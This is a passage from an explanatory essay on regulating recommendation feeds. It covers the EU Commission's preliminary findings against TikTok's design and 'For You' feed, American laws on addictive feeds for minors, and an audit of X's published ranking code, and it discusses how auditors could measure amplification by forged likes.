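The systemic risks in Article 34 include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public debate, fundamental rights, public health and minors.

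A feed that isn't based on profiling doesn't have to be chronological. A list of the most-liked posts in the country uses no information about the person reading it, so it seems to satisfy Article 38. But forged likes directly influence such a ranking, as they did in the *CoSimRec* simulations. Someone who wants protection from fake engagement should therefore ask how the alternative feed orders posts, as well as whether it uses their data.

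Under Articles 34 and 35, a company must explain how its product harms people. The law firm Slaughter and May says in a client briefing that the articles "rely on self-incrimination", which is awkward for a business that makes money from engagement. The firm adds that one would expect the law or official guidance to state the relevant risks clearly.

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment shows how this can go wrong. As Isola describes it, the company acknowledged that repeatedly watching similar videos can harm people's well-being even if each video follows the rules. It rated its "online engagement risks" as medium-high in severity and likely to occur, then lowered the overall rating to medium because of its countermeasures. The main countermeasure is "dispersion", which is meant to stop the system from recommending a long series of videos on the same sensitive theme.

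TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence for the lower rating. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether dispersion works. To show that, TikTok would need to report how often people see a fifth or tenth video on the same theme, with and without dispersion. It also doesn't state how much repetition it allows.

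### The findings against TikTok

The European Commission opened its wider investigation of TikTok in February 2024, and two of its preliminary findings this year concern the feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), from 6 February, covers endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission thought TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users. It also thought the tools for limiting screen time were too easy to dismiss, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

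The DSA does not define "addictive", as the University of Luxembourg notes, so the case against TikTok depends on whether the company dealt with foreseeable risks from its design. TikTok told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

The European Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November deal with the recommendations themselves. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind they see. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, and thinks TikTok neither assessed the risk adequately nor took effective measures against it.

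The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules. Officials told Martin and other journalists that, as far as they knew, no regulator anywhere had taken similar action against engagement-based recommendations.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would address the problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where a platform can't tell whether a user benefited from a session by how long it lasted. It would also make fake viewing time less useful to a manipulator, although forged likes would still work. But TikTok would lose its most plentiful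 source of information about users who watch a lot and rarely press anything.

TikTok's feed can show less of a subject, as it did with vaccines and climate change in Pecher and colleagues' audit. The audit didn't cover sadness or body image, but it suggests that personalised recommendations don't inevitably lead to rabbit holes.

TikTok rejected the November findings too. It said in a statement that the Commission's claims were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see (The Express Tribune, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects*, 2026).

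Both sets of findings are preliminary, and neither had led to a final decision as of 9 November 2026. TikTok can inspect the Commission's evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* ("EU Commission considers TikTok feed harmful"), notes that DSA cases have no fixed deadlines and that the Commission says it wants to fix the problem rather than punish the company. The case could therefore end in a settlement. TikTok closed another part of the investigation, on advertising transparency, by making binding commitments in December 2025.

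If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, doesn't publish that figure but reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. Actual fines have been far smaller. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for the design of its paid checkmark and for failures in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data.

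The Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. In September it proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying only on engagement to recommend content to children.

### American laws on addictive feeds

The main American laws on feeds protect only minors. California's SB 976, from 2024, bars services from giving an "addictive feed" to users they know are under 18 without a parent's consent. The term covers almost any feed that uses information about the viewer or their device to choose or order users' posts. It excludes search results unconnected to the user, and posts or creators the user has expressly asked for. Services must also let parents limit a child's time on such feeds, with a default of one hour a day.

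In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let most of the law take effect while a trade group's challenge to it continued (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children*, 2025). The court held that the companies would have to argue for their own feeds, and Meta, Google and TikTok then did so.

On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to suspend the rules on feeds while the companies' case proceeds (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The companies had argued that choosing posts for someone is a form of speech, like editing a newspaper, so the constitution's First Amendment protects it. Davila answered that a system that predicts what will keep each person engaged makes no judgement about the posts' meaning. He called such a feed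 "merely a mirror" of the user's own perceived interests.

If higher courts accept this reasoning, the government would have the most freedom to regulate feeds that rank purely by predicted reactions, which cause the most concern. It would have trouble ordering a company to adopt a particular alternative, since that would mean imposing an editorial judgement. The Ninth Circuit describes a range from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' revealed preferences. Ranking purely by predicted reactions falls at the second, weakly protected end, while a company that promotes civil argument or posts with support across parties is making more of an editorial judgement and could probably claim more protection.

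The ruling is not final. Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win, and the Supreme Court's 2024 content moderation decision, *Moody v. NetChoice*, did not settle when an algorithmic feed counts as expression. In September the three companies asked an appeals court to block the law, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

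California has since passed a second, stricter law, AB 1709, which bans addictive feeds, endless scrolling and automatic playback for under-16s from 1 January 2027. The same companies filed three suits against it in early November. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* that they also rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. TikTok argues that bookstores and television networks also select what they offer according to people's preferences.

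New York's SAFE for Kids Act is similar to SB 976. It requires parental consent for addictive feeds and night-time notifications, and takes effect on 25 January 2027 (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, 2026). It covers services that get at least 20% of their user activity from such feeds (Crowell & Moring, *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features*, 2026).

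None of these laws would have limited the campaign for Georgescu or the networks that reached American adults in 2020. They treat the feed as a health risk to children, though they could also reduce the teenage audience for manipulated posts. They also share a gap with Article 38. A single list of popular posts shown to everyone uses no personal information, so it would seem to fall outside California's definition of an addictive feed.

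### The danger of state control

Governments have their own interest in what people see, especially before elections. Meta argues in its suit that California's AB 1709 makes the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech", as Lecher (2026) reports in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, objects to New York's rules in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*. The US government has also accused the EU of censorship, and PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* notes that the dispute has led to threats of tariffs.

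Companies that profit from these feeds have a financial reason to appeal to free speech, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed AB 1709. It said the law was so broad that it would amount to a complete social media ban for teenagers. To find out who is under 16, a platform would also have to check the ages of other users, which could deter people who need to stay anonymous.

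The TikTok case shows how hard it is to regulate a ranking without judging what people say. The officials' finding of harm depends on what the videos are about, since nobody would have brought this case over an endless series of cooking videos. This is true even though the officials stressed that they were not asking TikTok to remove anything, and a ban on using viewing time to rank videos would treat every video alike. A government that can demand fewer lawful videos about sadness to protect public health could later cite public order to ask for fewer videos of protests.

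This is a reason to prefer rules about which signals a platform may use, or how many posts one account can place in a feed, over rules about subjects. Such rules are harder to turn against a government's critics, and courts can check whether a platform obeyed them. They still favour some speakers, as the limit on frequent posters did when it affected news organisations, so lawmakers should expect to defend that choice openly.

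Governments can also pressure platforms without making a rule. A minister can phone a company and ask it to demote a story, and the company may agree because it fears a fine or a tariff. Users would see only that a post did badly. Outside checks on ranking are therefore as useful against governments as against platforms.

### What X's published code leaves out

Reading the code is the most direct way to check a feed, but it is rare. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had inspected source code, an audit of news apps. Bekavac and Mayer have now read X's code, using the September 2025 release of about 615,000 lines. They did not cover the rebuilt system that X published in January 2026.

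There was too much code to read sensibly from beginning to end, so they first used X's public statements to list parts of the system worth checking. Then they worked backwards from the code that assembles the finished For You feed, tracing each decision to whatever produced it. They set aside components the current feed no longer uses. Each trace ended either at something they could read or at something X had not released, and they sorted the components into four classes.

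| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are dropped |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | A cut to strangers' posts, to 0.75 of their score unless X has changed it |
| III. Interface only | That a decision happens and what kind of answer comes back | The labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
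| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

One example is a reply by a paying subscriber that appears as a candidate in a stranger's feed. The age limit is easy to verify. If X uses the published values, the reductions for replies and for posts by strangers multiply the score by 0.75 × 0.75, leaving about 56% of the original. But the model that produces the score isn't in the release, so an auditor can calculate the size of the reduction but not the score it applies to.

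They found 13 places where code that runs depends on something X withheld, including the main ranking model, the instructions given to Grok, the criteria for evergreen posts, and the switches that turn parts of the system on or off. All 30 ranking weights are set to zero in the published code, and X fills in the real values elsewhere. The 2025 release falls well short of what Elon Musk described when the company first released its code in 2023. He said outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see.

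Grok makes the feed harder to check. It can label posts as spam, low quality or "slop", but the code doesn't define these terms. Even if X published Grok's instructions, an auditor who ran the model again on the same post might get a different label, so the auditor would also need the labels X stored at the time.

One label records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, it is for measurement only and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. X can also log how many posts of each kind a particular person saw, although this is off by default. Such counts would help anyone studying political amplification, but they would also reveal something about each user's politics. The code can't show whether X keeps them or uses them elsewhere.

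Another 36 missing values looked like dead ends, but the researchers found that they belonged to code from 2023 that the feed no longer uses. Without this check, they would have reported on mechanisms that X had already abandoned.

X's later release of its weights fills a similar gap for the new system, provided the system uses those values, which outsiders can't confirm. Even complete code would show only what the system can do. An auditor would need records from the running system to know how often it does each thing.

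### Does publishing the rules help manipulators?

Bekavac and Mayer accept that publishing every moderation rule or safety threshold would help coordinated groups avoid them. European Commission officials used the same argument when they told journalists that they had to keep their tests of TikTok secret so that platforms couldn't game them.

The risk depends on what the platform publishes. People can use published ranking weights to see what the platform rewards, but they can also learn much of this by trial and error, as publishers did on Facebook. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives limited protection against ragebait, and it favours large operators, who can afford more tests than a charity or a local newspaper.

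Detection rules are different, because publishing them can help manipulators evade them. Suppose a platform discounts likes that arrive within five minutes of each other. A seller of fake likes who doesn't know this has to guess how far apart to space them, and loses money on each wrong guess. If the platform publishes the limit, the seller can set the software to six minutes and avoid those losses.

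Platforms could reasonably publish the ranking's aims, its weights and the general kinds of behaviour it penalises, while showing the exact thresholds only to regulators and approved researchers. Secrecy would still disadvantage honest users. If a charity's petition disappeared from people's feeds because the system had treated its supporters as coordinated, the charity would need to know that reason before it could appeal, even if the platform didn't disclose the exact threshold.

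### What auditors would need to measure coordinated amplification

To measure how much reach a campaign gains from forged reactions, auditors would need records that no published code contains. These would have to show which posts appeared in which feeds and when, and whether each post got there through a follow, a reshare or a recommendation. Auditors would also need the reactions from accounts the platform has since deleted, and its reasons for treating those accounts as a network. Researchers did not have all of these records even for the networks Meta removed around the 2020 election.

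The records alone would show that a post received bought likes and then reached many people, but the post might have spread without them. Bekavac and Mayer suggest comparing a model's scores for matched posts with one input switched on and off. Auditors could switch suspicious likes on and off in the same way, but this would reveal only the likes' direct effect on the score, because a higher score brings real viewers whose reactions raise the post further.

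A platform could measure more of the effect with an experiment that ignores suspicious reactions when building the feeds of a random 1% of users. If the promoted posts fill 50 of every 10,000 places in ordinary feeds but only 20 in this group's feeds, forged reactions account for at least 30 of the 50. The true number would probably be higher, because genuine likes from everyone else would still help the promoted posts reach the 1%.

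To include those later effects, the platform could randomly choose half of the posts with suspicious likes and ignore those likes for all users. Auditors could then compare how many real people saw each half. This resembles the Reddit experiment, but it would use the forgers' own likes instead of adding new ones.

Platforms already run experiments like this for their own purposes. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, cited by Martin, the company excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing those users with the rest could show whether the changes worked, which is evidence that TikTok's risk assessment lacked. Such experiments also need outside oversight. One of the excluded users was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

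Viewing records are sensitive because they can reveal someone's health, religion or politics. Researchers could study them without taking copies if the platform ran their analysis and returned only totals. An independent auditor would need to check that the platform had used complete data.

In Europe, Article 40 could give approved researchers much of this access, but getting data has been difficult so far. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's arrangements for giving researchers public data did not work properly, and two months later it fined X partly for failures in data access. Researchers requesting internal logs and experiments would be asking the companies for considerably more.
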